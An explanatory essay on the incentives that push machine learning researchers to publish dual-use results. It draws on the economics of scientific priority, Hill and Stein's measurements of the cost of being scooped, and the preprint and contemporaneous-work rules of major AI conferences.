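# Why machine learning researchers publish rather than withhold: priority, career credit and recruitment

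## What is withholding, and why does science reward publication?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. Its researchers have a strong custom of publishing their findings, often with the code. Some of this research is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and a researcher with such a result may consider withholding it. Withholding means keeping all or part of a research result from the public, temporarily or permanently, for any reason.

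Suppose a doctoral student has written a paper on an easy way to make several popular chatbots ignore their safeguards. She can post it immediately as a preprint, which is a paper made public before or without review by other experts, usually on a server called arXiv. She can hold it for three months while the companies fix the fault. She can post the argument and the measurements but leave out the working code. Or she can keep the whole thing private, perhaps telling only the companies.

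### Forms of withholding

Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide a release decision into content (what comes out), timing (when) and distribution (who gets it). The student's three-month wait changes the timing, cutting the code changes the content, and a private warning to the companies changes the distribution. She can also combine these by warning the companies now, publishing the paper in spring, and never releasing the code. Computer security researchers commonly delay publication so that defenders can act before attackers read about a flaw. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised similar options for AI, including assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern and sharing some offensive cybersecurity work only among trusted organisations.

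Publishing a result without its method still helps others find the method. The economist Paul David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, points out that "the knowledge that something can be done is itself an important step" toward finding out how. If the student publishes her success rates but leaves out the method, every reader still learns that a cheap method exists and is worth looking for. Those readers include would-be misusers, as well as rival researchers who may then publish the missing part themselves.

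Machine learning researchers commonly withhold some of their work. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that few researchers or labs always publish a system that others can run, and many papers lack the data, models or source code needed for a straightforward replication. The reasons are often practical or commercial and unrelated to misuse.

### Safety and commerce as motives

Two motives for withholding matter most here. Safety-motivated withholding is holding back results because publishing them might help someone do harm, while commercial secrecy is doing so because it might help a competitor. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers who held results back in 2018 usually did so for intellectual property reasons, so the commercial motive was more common and the safety motive was newer.

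Withholding for safety and withholding for competitive advantage can look identical from outside. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing GPT-4. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites this as an example of a company keeping its work internal. Its participants suggested that internal models could also give their developers serious advantages, possibly by speeding up their research. A six-month delay can serve both purposes, and outsiders who see only the delay cannot tell how much each mattered.

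One rough test of the motive for withholding is whom the withholder is willing to tell. A company that finds a dangerous weakness in its own chatbot and fears misuse has a reason to warn competitors whose chatbots may share the weakness. If it fears competition instead, it will least want to tell those competitors. The test fails when both motives are present, which is common because a technique that makes a model more capable is often valuable and dangerous for the same reason.

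This ambiguity causes distrust. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concern about malicious applications. Some researchers supported the decision, but others openly criticized it, and one suggested that it was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya, who recount the episode, want established processes for publication decisions, partly so that labs cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

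### How a published result becomes a career

The student's choice is harder because it affects her career as well as the risk of misuse. Science rewards researchers for publishing their work.

The process starts when she discloses the result by writing it up and submitting it for peer review, in which other researchers read and score the paper and recommend that the organisers accept or reject it. In machine learning the most prestigious places to publish are conferences more than journals, above all NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that it accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions in 2026. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, after 18,054 reviewers had written 76,139 reviews. *Reflections on the 2025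 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 in 2025. About one submission in four gets in, and submissions keep rising. For its 2027 conference, ICLR has limited every author to 20 papers and submissions by new authors to one.

Publishing also brings the student recognition. Researchers who build on her work cite it, meaning that they name her paper in theirs, and the number of citations is a rough measure of its influence. But her peers credit her with the finding only if she had it first. This recognition is called priority. If another group publishes the same or a very similar result before her, it has scooped her, and she can expect fewer citations for the same work.

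Recognition then brings a researcher rewards, which David lists as the esteem of colleagues, better access to research resources, promotion with higher pay, positions of influence in professional bodies, and prizes. Publication credit here means all the reputation, citations and career chances that a researcher gains from a published paper.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of this system in 1957. He described a norm of "communism" among scientists, under which findings belong to everyone and a discoverer cannot charge others for using them or forbid their use. A scientist who publishes therefore gives up nearly all the rights an owner normally has. The one property right left is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in bringing the result about, as Merton put it in a passage that the economist Carolyn Stein quotes in her lectures on *The Economics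 of Science*. This explains why scientists who would never charge for an idea will fight for years over who had it first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. It also explains why they hurry to publish. Merton later collected 264 cases in which more than one scientist had made the same discovery, so a researcher who withholds a result has some reason to think that somebody else is close to it.

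### Why pay the first to tell?

Economists later asked what purpose the rule Merton described served. The best-known answer comes from Partha Dasgupta and Paul David's *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), which begins with two properties of knowledge as a commodity. When one person uses an idea, as much of it remains for everyone else, and once the idea is out, its discoverer can hardly stop others from using it. Economists call a good with both properties a public good. Markets pay too little for public goods because people who can benefit for free have no reason to share the cost. Ideas are also hard to sell because a sensible buyer wants to inspect an idea before paying, and a buyer who has inspected it already has a good part of it.

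According to AcaWiki's summary of *Toward a new economics of science*, a government can get around this by doing the research itself, granting the discoverer a monopoly, or subsidising research without giving anyone exclusive rights. Monopolies, such as patents, let discoverers profit but restrict use of the knowledge. Subsidies leave the knowledge free to use but create a new problem for the funder, because outsiders find it very costly to monitor scientific work. A university that sees a researcher turn up at the laboratory still can't tell how hard she is thinking or whether her problem is worth the effort.

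So the funder has to pay for results, and it needs other experts to judge those results, which they can do only if they see them. Under the priority rule, credit goes to whoever discloses first, so a researcher who wants the reward must share the knowledge quickly. This means selfish scientists will publish as well as generous ones. Giorgio Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) wrote that priority "provides an incentive scheme for disclosure".

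Credit goes only to the first researcher to report a result because repeating it adds far less. David compares the researcher to a miner. A second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first, so the second miner should earn about the same, but a second paper reporting the same result is useful mainly as a check. Paying only those who are first would make science a frightening way to earn a living, so most researchers also draw a fixed salary, which in universities usually comes with teaching. The salary protects them against bad luck, and those who are first receive credit on top of it.

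Dasgupta and David saw flaws in the arrangement. Researchers care enormously about who makes a discovery, but society has little interest in it, so some of the effort they put into racing one another is wasted. According to AcaWiki's interpretation, they considered the system a delicate balance that works well and warned that small reforms could do unintended harm.

### What silence earns

Under the same rule, a student who keeps her result private has no paper for reviewers to judge or colleagues to cite. She still receives her stipend, but she earns none of the variable part of her reward, which decides who gets the next job. If she finds a method in the winter and another group finds and posts it in the summer, that group gets the credit and her notes count for nothing. Delaying publication carries the same risk for as long as the delay lasts. Publishing without the code hurts her less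 because the claim is public, although other scientists tend to trust a result less when they cannot see how its author obtained it.

Any good a researcher does by withholding a result is also invisible. If her silence prevented an attack, there is no event to show for it, and no committee can weigh it against a rival candidate's twelve papers. Preventing harm is itself a public good. Its benefits are spread thinly over many people who will never know who protected them, so an economist would expect individuals to do too little of it without some special reward. The priority rule provides such a reward for supplying knowledge, but no reward of similar strength exists for restraint.

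In most of science, and in most of machine learning, the rule is useful because it pushes researchers to publish results that nobody has a good reason to hold back. Openness speeds up the checking of claims, spares researchers from repeating one another's work, and gets a finding to people with skills and equipment that its discoverer lacks.

Publication can also improve safety. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) notes that the same publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to prevent the misuse. The student's paper might teach a criminal how to get past a chatbot's safeguards, but it might also reach a small company whose chatbot has the same fault and which she would never have thought to warn. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether defenders can act on the information. A company can often repair a chatbot, but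 people who answer the phone can do much less to protect themselves against a published method for imitating a voice. Secrecy also has drawbacks, since restricted release can leave control over AI with a few wealthy groups and countries.

A citation earns a researcher the same credit whether the paper helped attackers or defenders more. This hardly matters for the great majority of papers. But when publishing does more harm than good, researchers are still rewarded for doing it and bear the full loss themselves if they withhold.

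### Students, university groups and companies

Withholding a result hurts some researchers' careers more than others. A doctoral student with two papers may need a third to get a job, while a tenured professor can do without one more. But the professor rarely decides alone. A university group needs results to show its funders, and its papers usually have several authors, so a supervisor who withholds a result for safety reasons also denies credit to students who may have done most of the work. A single impatient co-author can also undo the decision.

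Companies, by contrast, have a standing reason to withhold findings, because the income from a discovery generally depends on controlling it. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, distinguish scientists, who add to knowledge that everyone may use, from technologists, who seek the private income a discovery can bring. The difference is especially sharp at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes firms with multi-billion-dollar valuations that attract leading talent with ever-growing pay. These firms also race, but largely for customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports an objection to restraint from inside the industry, that a lab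 which slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. Unlike a student racing for priority, a lab can keep a finding secret and still compete.

Companies feel some pressure to publish. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), labs send their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company's own report lacks. That probably overstates how much labs need the conference, since they can publish reports on their own websites at any time, an objection the paper addresses. A stronger pressure comes from the staff. Many scientists who join a company want to go on publishing as they did at university, a wish economists call a taste for science. In *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (2013), Joshua Gans, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern treat the resulting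 conflict as something firms and their scientists have to bargain over.

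## How much does a researcher lose by waiting?

A researcher's expected loss from being scooped during a delay depends on how likely a rival is to publish first and how much credit the slower team still gets. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured both in structural biology, whose researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They also modelled how the fear of being scooped changes the time scientists spend on their work.

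### A model of racing and waiting

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) imagine two scientists who have the same idea at about the same time. Each decides how much to invest in getting started, for example by writing a grant proposal or producing preliminary results, and investing more makes her more likely to get started. A scientist who gets started then chooses how long to work before publishing, without knowing whether her rival has started or how far along the rival is.

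Projects differ in their potential, which is the credit a perfectly executed version would earn. Quality is the share of that potential a scientist achieves. It rises with the time she spends on the project, but more and more slowly. Whoever publishes first gets a larger reward than the runner-up, who still gets some reward.

A scientist with no rival has only her own impatience to consider, since credit next year is worth less to her than credit today. She keeps working as long as the project improves faster than she discounts the future. If Q(m) is the quality after m months, Q′(m) is the speed at which it is improving, and r is her monthly discount rate, she stops when

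Q′(m) / Q(m) = r

A possible rival makes each extra month more expensive. Hill and Stein show that both scientists now stop earlier, when the rate of improvement has fallen only as far as r plus a term for the risk of losing. Setting the winner's reward at 1 and letting the loser forfeit a share s of it, their condition becomes

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + gs / (Δ(2 − gs))

Here g is the chance that the rival has started, and each scientist thinks the rival's starting date is equally likely to fall anywhere within Δ months of her own. The extra term disappears if there is no rival or if the runner-up loses nothing. It grows when a rival is more likely, when the runner-up loses more, or when the two probably started close together.

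Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an even chance she has a rival, and that any rival would have started within 12 months of her. If the loser forfeits 21% of the credit, the extra term is about 0.5% a month. If the loser forfeits all of it, the term is about 2.8%. Leaving impatience aside, a scientist who expects the loser to get no credit will publish once the gain from another month's work falls to about 2.8%, while one who expects the loser to forfeit 21% will keep working until it falls to about 0.5%.

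This condition doesn't include the project's potential. An important project is worth more whether she hurries or not, so importance alone gives her no reason to hurry. Potential matters at the earlier stage, because both scientists invest more in starting a project that promises more credit. Each is then more likely to have a rival, and so stops sooner. The most promising projects therefore attract the most entrants, and scientists rush them the most. Society benefits equally whichever of the two wins, so it would be better off if both took as long as a scientist working alone.

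Suppose that some of the time before publication goes to a safety review, in which the researcher asks outsiders how someone might misuse the result or gives a company time to fix a fault. The model implies that competition will shorten this review most for the results that most groups are pursuing. Even a hurried researcher does some ordinary polishing because it earns credit, but a purely selfish one would skip a review that only protects strangers, even without rivals. A researcher who cares about the harm would do some review, but competition would shorten it as it does the polishing.

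### Do scientists rush their most important work?

Hill and Stein tested the model with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit the protein structures they have solved. The archive scores every structure on objective measures, such as how much detail the X-ray data show and how well the proposed structure fits those data. It also records when each team collected its data and when it deposited the structure, and the gap between those dates shows roughly how long the team worked on it.

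Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts known beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, from a baseline of roughly 1.8 years, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap also appeared among projects under the same senior scientist, so careless scientists choosing high-potential proteins cannot explain it.

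The drop in quality is large, but the time saved is modest. Clancy's *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?* notes that in an early draft of the study, races cut research time only from about 1.9 years to 1.7.

Controlling for protein size, since important proteins might be harder to solve, barely changed the results. A more telling check compares other scientists with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. Only 19% of these groups' structures led to a published paper, compared with 83% for other scientists. The groups spent slightly longer on structures with higher potential, while other scientists spent less time on them. Using the groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition makes other scientists finish high-potential structures more than four months faster than low-potential ones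 and lowers the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

This suggests that employers can weaken the urge to rush by rewarding something other than papers. The structural-genomics groups took about a year less per structure on average, partly because they seldom wrote a paper to go with it, but they did not hurry more when a structure had more potential. The quality of their structures also fell somewhat as potential rose, though less steeply, and people who choose such jobs may have cared less about priority to begin with.

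A survey experiment avoids that last problem by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that a rival was unlikely. The first group said they would take 11 months to finish, and the second said 17. The group facing a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. Scientists in every other field surveyed, from ecology to optics, also said they would finish sooner if they faced a rival. The projects were imagined, but the answers agree with what the archive shows scientists doing.

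In structural biology, later teams usually repair the damage by solving the protein's structure again. The first improvement takes about three years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. A skipped safety review is harder to fix, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous method once others have copied it.

### What the loser of a race gives up

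The same archive shows who lost a race and how much they lost. Journals require structural biologists to deposit a structure in the archive before publishing it. The archive keeps the structure secret for usually two to six months, then releases it at about the time the paper appears. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year. So a team that deposits its structure before a rival's is released must have finished without seeing the rival's answer. If the rival's structure is then released first, the rival has scooped the team.

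Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one of them, teams at the University of California, Irvine and at Leiden University deposited nearly identical structures a week apart in spring 2013. Irvine's came out in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine's paper in *Science* received 52 citations over five years, while Leiden's, in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*, received 39.

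That case is fairly typical. Across all the races, losing had these effects:

- **Publication:** losing teams were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish at all, against a rate of 88% for winners.
- **Journal rank:** they were about 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals.
- **Citations:** their projects received 21% fewer citations over five years and were 24% less likely to be among the most-cited tenth of papers.

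The loser keeps about 44% of the two teams' combined citations, whereas in many economic models of races, the loser gets none. Winners were slightly more likely to come from top universities, but adjusting for differences like this hardly changed the estimates.

Scooped papers lose citations mostly because editors and reviewers keep them out of better journals. When both papers reached a ranked journal, the scooped paper had 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Scooped papers did sometimes get into *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, but 90% of those were already under review when the rival paper came out. A field can therefore reduce the penalty by changing what its editors and reviewers accept. In 2018, *PLoS Biology* adopted a policy of considering papers that confirm or extend a recently published study.

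Over the next five years, members of losing teams also received 20% fewer citations to their other papers. Novices (those who had first published no more than seven years earlier) received 34% fewer, compared with 16% fewer for veterans. Novices were also 12% less likely to publish anything further in the life sciences in that period. Those who stayed published about as many papers as before. The ten-year estimates are smaller and too imprecise to show whether the damage lasts.

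The winner's share of the credit also depends on how well known each team is. Hill and Stein divided the teams into better-known and lesser-known halves, based on the citations each team's record would predict. A better-known team that beat a lesser-known one received 65% of their combined citations, while a lesser-known team that beat a better-known one received only 46%. Between evenly matched teams, the winner received about 55%.

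These shares imply that being first adds about 11 percentage points for either team, raising the lesser-known team from 35% to 46% and the better-known team from 54% to 65%. Because the lesser-known team's share is smaller, an unknown researcher who waits and loses the race gives up proportionally more, nearly a quarter of the share that winning would have brought, compared with about a sixth for a better-known researcher.

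### What scientists fear they will lose

Scientists expect much worse than this. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, then to estimate the chance that a rival would publish first and what would happen if the rival's paper appeared in *Science*. The table compares their answers with the measured figures for all projects and with those for the projects most like the imagined one, where a leading journal was involved and the losing researchers found out early that they had been beaten.

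| | Believed | Measured, all projects | Measured, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rival publishing first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing afterwards | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost if beaten | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |
| Expected loss of citations | 16% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The bottom row multiplies the chance of losing by the citations lost. On their own beliefs, these scientists should expect to lose about a sixth of a paper's citations because a rival might publish first. On the measured figures, the expected loss is around 1% or less. Hill and Stein's 2020 draft used slightly different inputs, including a believed chance of 25% and a measured loss of 20%, which give expected losses of about 15% on the scientists' beliefs and 0.6% on the measured figures. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists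 Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025).

The fear may be less exaggerated than the table suggests. In the archive data, a scoop counts only when two teams solve nearly the same protein, but a scientist may also feel scooped by a paper that makes a similar point about a related protein. Only 9% of the scientists contacted answered the survey, and those who worry most about being scooped may have been the most likely to reply.

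The multiplication also counts only one paper's citations and ignores the damage to later work, which is worst for novices. Including that damage changes the average little, since a 3% chance of losing 34% of later citations is an expected loss of about 1%. But the average means little to a student with one important paper, who can't spread the risk over many projects. Most importantly, the 3% is the chance of losing a race during the ordinary wait between submission and publication, and a researcher who deliberately holds back a paper adds months in which a rival could publish first.

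### The price of a six-month delay

Suppose that a researcher delays a finished paper, and that each month there is a 5% chance that a rival will publish the same result. This rate is invented, and it is several times higher than the one in structural biology, where a 3% risk is spread over a wait of two to six months. The chance that no rival publishes within six months is 0.95^6, or about 73.5%, so the chance of being scooped is about 26.5%. The expected loss also depends on how much credit the researcher would lose by being scooped.

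| Credit forfeited if beaten | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (as measured) | 3.0% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| 59% (as feared) | 8.4% | 15.6% | 27.1% |
| 100% (winner takes all) | 14.3% | 26.5% | 46.0% |

A researcher who shares the biologists' fears would expect to lose almost three times as much from the same delay as one who knows the measured penalty. Correcting that belief would make waiting easier without changing any rule or reward.

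The penalty depends on how far behind the winner a paper is. In Hill and Stein's races, papers released within a month of the winner's lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost 50%. If the penalty rises in a straight line between those points, the expected loss from the six-month delay falls from 5.6% to about 3%, because a rival who publishes during the delay will usually be only a few months ahead. With a longer delay, the rival could be further ahead and the penalty larger. Differences in project quality may also explain part of the pattern, since teams with weaker projects may take longer to publish.

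However, the teams in these races had generally submitted their papers to a journal by the time they lost, and a researcher who is withholding a result has not. She is more like the teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. Those teams had a larger citation gap, 28%. Many salvaged their projects by adding more structures or studying how the protein works, and they took about 1.4 years longer than the teams that lost later. A researcher who loses her race during a safety delay could do the same if she has the time.

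### How far this applies to machine learning

Neither study covers machine learning. The survey experiment included physics, chemistry and social psychology but no computing field, so applying its results to machine learning takes some judgement.

Hill and Stein expect researchers to rush when they agree on which problems are important, when they would lose a lot by finishing second, and when steady effort improves the work. Much of machine learning fits this description. Many groups compete on the same benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and can see which improvements would impress their colleagues. More experiments and more careful comparisons usually make a paper more convincing. A researcher who takes up an unfashionable question has fewer rivals and can take her time.

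The penalty for losing an exact race may be smaller in machine learning than in structural biology. A protein has one shape, so a second team that solves it mostly confirms the first. Two groups that find ways past chatbot safeguards may use different methods, test different chatbots and offer different explanations, so readers have reason to cite both. But partial overlap is also more common, and a reviewer who has just read a similar paper may find the next one less novel even though nobody has duplicated it. The custom of posting preprints also affects the risk of being beaten, since it lets a researcher claim a result as soon as she has written it up.

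Speed probably matters more in machine learning than in structural biology. A protein's shape stays the same however long a researcher waits to publish it, but a machine learning result is often a comparison with the best current methods. If a researcher finds that her method beats all others and then waits six months, another group may do better with a different one. That group won't have scooped her in Hill and Stein's sense, but her main claim will no longer be true. Something similar happened in structural biology when laboratories were racing to find protein shapes by experiment and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict them from sequence data.

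In the model, ageing works like greater impatience, because it raises r whether or not there is a rival. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a result loses 3% of its value each month. It then loses about 17% over six months, three times the expected loss from scooping at the measured penalty. If the student with a way past chatbots' safeguards waits until the companies have fixed the fault, she publishes an attack that no longer works on chatbots that people may have stopped using. Proof that she had the result first would protect her against a rival, but it would not stop the result from losing value as it ages.

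## How does machine learning decide who was first?

Machine learning researchers judge who had a result first by which paper became public first, as no official body rules on priority. The usual proof is a date on arXiv, where a preprint often appears months before any conference accepts the paper.

### From finished experiment to accepted paper

Suppose the student who found a way past chatbots' safeguards finished her experiments in August 2026 and aimed for ICLR's 2027 conference. ICLR scheduled submissions for September, the release of reviews for October 29 and decisions for December 9. Even if all goes well, she waits about three months for a decision. If ICLR rejects the paper, she can revise it for ICML and wait again. ICML's 2026 conference, held in July, had a January 28 deadline for full papers.

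A researcher can get a public date much sooner than through peer review by posting the paper on arXiv. The upload takes minutes. Preprint servers only do basic screening, for problems such as plagiarism, and typically post a paper within a few days, as Zhou, Chen and colleagues note in *Everyone Else Does It* (2025). ICLR and NeurIPS both let authors post preprints while a paper is under review, and NeurIPS (2026) says its rules should allow authors to have "the date-stamp of a public preprint". Other researchers can cite the preprint as soon as it is posted, and many authors announce it on social media.

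How far a pause to assess the risks sets the researcher back depends on when she takes it. Before submission, a short pause can cause a long delay because the three big conferences each have only one deadline a year. If she needs another week to hear back from the chatbot companies and misses ICLR's September deadline, she has to wait four months for the next one, ICML's in January. If she had finished in early October instead, she could have spent three months on the same checks without missing a deadline.

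She could also submit on time and hold back only the preprint. NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential, and it makes a rejected paper public only if the authors ask. If she submits there, only the reviewers and organisers will see her method for several months, and the companies could use that time to repair their chatbots. Her paper moves toward acceptance just as fast, but it has no public date, so a rival who posts during those months will appear to have been first.

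If a researcher withdraws her paper from ICLR after the submission deadline, the conference keeps it on its public website and immediately adds her name. ICLR also publishes rejected papers with their authors' names. A researcher therefore has to settle any worry about misuse before the deadline, because submitting a paper commits her to disclosing it.

Researchers who wait until the conference to share a paper also get less attention for it. One researcher told Zhou and colleagues that he used preprints to advertise his papers before a conference, because readers get lost once all the papers come out together. A researcher who decides to keep her method private after NeurIPS has accepted her paper would probably have to give up the publication.

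### Why the arXiv date usually settles it

An arXiv date is good evidence of who was first because the server sets it early and the author can't change it later. Acceptance is a poor guide because any one conference accepts only about one in four submissions, so the earlier of two papers with the same result may easily be accepted later. A doctoral student interviewed by Zhou and colleagues said that a team whose paper is rejected has no proof that it did the work unless it has posted a preprint.

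Acceptance matters for career credit. ICLR says one purpose of peer review is to help institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure and grants, and five of the 15 people Zhou and colleagues interviewed complained that preprints get little formal recognition. A student therefore wants both an early preprint date and a later acceptance, and waiting for acceptance before posting doesn't help establish priority.

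### Rules on contemporaneous work

An author can't respond to a rival paper that came out just before the deadline, so conferences tell reviewers to treat very recent papers as contemporaneous work, meaning work done independently at about the same time, and not to hold them against a submission. The three big conferences define contemporaneous work differently. The table draws on the NeurIPS handbook, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* and ICLR's reviewer guide.

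| Conference | Rival papers that count as contemporaneous | Rival papers found only on arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Those that appeared online after March 1, 2026 | Same rule |
| ICML 2026 | Those made public less than two months before the full-paper deadline | Same rule |
| ICLR 2026 | Those published at a peer-reviewed venue within two months of the full-paper deadline | Authors need not compare their work with them, whatever their date |

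NeurIPS expects authors to cite and discuss contemporaneous papers, and to run comparisons where they can. ICML doesn't require authors to mention them. ICLR encourages authors to cite the ones they know of, but doesn't allow reviewers to reject a paper for lacking a comparison with them.

These rules help an author who waits a little. Suppose a student had her result on October 1, 2025, and submitted it to ICML on January 28, 2026. If a rival posted the same result on December 15, reviewers had to treat the two papers as independent. If the rival posted it on November 1, that paper counted as prior work, even though she had finished a month earlier. If she instead held her paper for NeurIPS in the spring, the December paper also counted as prior work, because it came out before March 1.

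The window runs back from the deadline, regardless of when she got her result, so a longer delay gives her no extra protection. At the invented 5% monthly risk of being scooped used earlier, a six-month delay carries a 26.5% chance that a rival publishes first. A two-month window covers the last two months and leaves four exposed, so the chance that a rival paper counts against her falls to about 18.5%.

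ICLR's rule gives more protection to authors who wait, since they need not compare their work with a rival preprint, even one that is a year old. That protection ends two months after a conference or journal publishes the rival's paper. Reviewers also have discretion that no rule removes. The chairs of ICLR's 2027 conference say that judging whether a finding is new, unexpected and important is entirely subjective, and a reviewer who read the rival's preprint in the autumn may find the student's paper stale in the winter. In a survey of language-processing researchers by Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, published in *The Double Bind* (2026), one respondent complained that reviewers expect authors to comment on every new arXiv paper, though the field's own policy is more lenient.

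A contemporaneous-work rule can get a paper accepted, but readers will usually credit the idea to the paper they saw first. NeurIPS also gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble a contemporaneous paper, in case of plagiarism, so the author may have to explain the resemblance. An author who didn't publish right away needs other evidence of when she had the result, such as a cryptographic commitment, a short published code that can later be checked against a text kept secret until then.

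### Why researchers post early

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on AI, human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), or both. Five of them posted every paper they wrote and two had never posted any. Visibility was a consideration for 13, and nine said posting was the norm in their field. Many also posted to get around peer review, which seven found too slow and 11 criticised as poor or too strict. Some wanted a finished paper to show employers while it was still under review.

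Fear of being scooped came up often. One doctoral student remembered two very similar papers whose arXiv dates were two days apart, and thought either team would have been scooped if it hadn't posted. He attributed the coincidence to how many people use the same deep learning methods and think about similar problems. Another worried that acceptance could take a year or more, and that by then somebody else would usually have had the same idea. A third described arXiv as "kind of like an insurance" because a paper that comes out late loses citations to whichever paper was already available.

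Several participants had also started posting once they had submitted, instead of waiting for acceptance, partly because conferences had dropped their restrictions.

Interviews with fifteen people can show why researchers post, but not how common each reason is. Seven were doctoral students, who have more to lose from a scoop than professors do, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that participants tended to hold strong opinions about preprints and peer review. The story of the two papers is one person's recollection, and because both teams posted, it doesn't show what the slower team would have lost had it not posted. None of the planned interview questions asked about misuse, so the study gives no direct evidence of how these researchers would treat a dangerous result.

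The same fear can lead researchers to post before a paper is ready. Critics of early posting point to the surge of manuscripts on arXiv a day or two after a big deadline. Some are half-finished, with experiments too weak to support their claims, and their authors may plan to upload a better version later. Readers waste time on them or draw wrong conclusions. Ten of the people Zhou and colleagues interviewed shared this concern about quality, and one complained of overclaiming and incomplete work.

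Defenders of free posting argue that it protects researchers, especially those early in their careers. Once a paper is on arXiv, its author has a public claim to the result if a rival rediscovers it or a reader takes the idea, and a hostile reviewer can no longer stop others from seeing the paper. Defenders say the main drawback is that well-known authors do better when reviewers can find out who they are, but they consider this effect too small to justify restrictions.

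The defenders have the better case for most papers, since a weak preprint does limited damage and its author can replace it. Their argument is less convincing for a paper that could help someone do harm. A preprint protects an author's claim to be first only if she posts before her rival, which leaves less time for every kind of checking. She can add a missing experiment in a later version, but people who downloaded the first version still have the method.

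### How computational linguistics gave up a collective delay

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It once restricted when researchers could post preprints. From 2018, ACL rejected a submission if its authors posted a preprint under their own names between a month before the deadline and the decision. The aim was to keep reviewing anonymous, because reviewers tend to favour famous authors and institutions. ACL also forbade authors to update an existing preprint during this period, so that they could not engage in "flag planting", which is posting a placeholder early to claim an idea and filling in the work afterwards.

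The ban removed some of the pressure to hurry, though it had nothing to do with misuse. An author who held back her preprint was at no disadvantage to others submitting to the same conference, because they had to hold theirs back too.

Under ACL's embargo, authors could still post freely until a month before the deadline, and a graduate student told Pranav and colleagues that people at better-resourced institutions found it easier to finish early enough to do so. ACL also had no power over researchers who sent their papers elsewhere. Critics said the embargo hurt junior researchers most, because they could not promote their work when they needed to be noticed, and similar work might appear online before they were allowed to post theirs.

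ACL's *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* asked the community about letting authors post and publicise their papers at any time, which it said would amount to cancelling the anonymity-period ban. On January 12, 2024, ACL adopted a working group's recommendations to allow this. The change first applied to the February 15 deadline, although ACL still cautioned authors not to overpublicise work under review.

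Pranav and colleagues then looked for arXiv versions of nearly 47,000 papers that appeared at ACL venues between 2019 and 2025. The share posted before the submission deadline rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. It nearly doubled in 2024, the year ACL lifted the ban, but the repeal doesn't explain the whole increase because early posting was already spreading.

Early posting may also bring better reviews. Among accepted papers from the 50 institutions that publish most, those with an early preprint scored an average of 3.25 out of 5, against 3.05 for those without. Reviewers may have been impressed by names they recognised, or these institutions may post their stronger papers sooner. Papers from other institutions also scored higher on average with an early preprint, but those differences were not statistically significant. Papers from the countries that publish least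 scored slightly lower with an early preprint, though that gap could easily be due to chance.

Of the 75 researchers in the field whom Pranav and colleagues surveyed, about half liked being able to share work sooner, but more than half thought the field moved too fast. Two in five felt that other people's preprints overshadowed their own work. Even researchers who would prefer a slower field gain nothing by slowing down if others don't.

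ACL's members might tolerate a delay better if it covered only the few papers that could help someone do harm, because it would burden the field far less. But the authors it covered would have to wait while everyone else posted, including rivals at other conferences, and that was one of the main complaints about the old ban.

### Posting is quick and permanent

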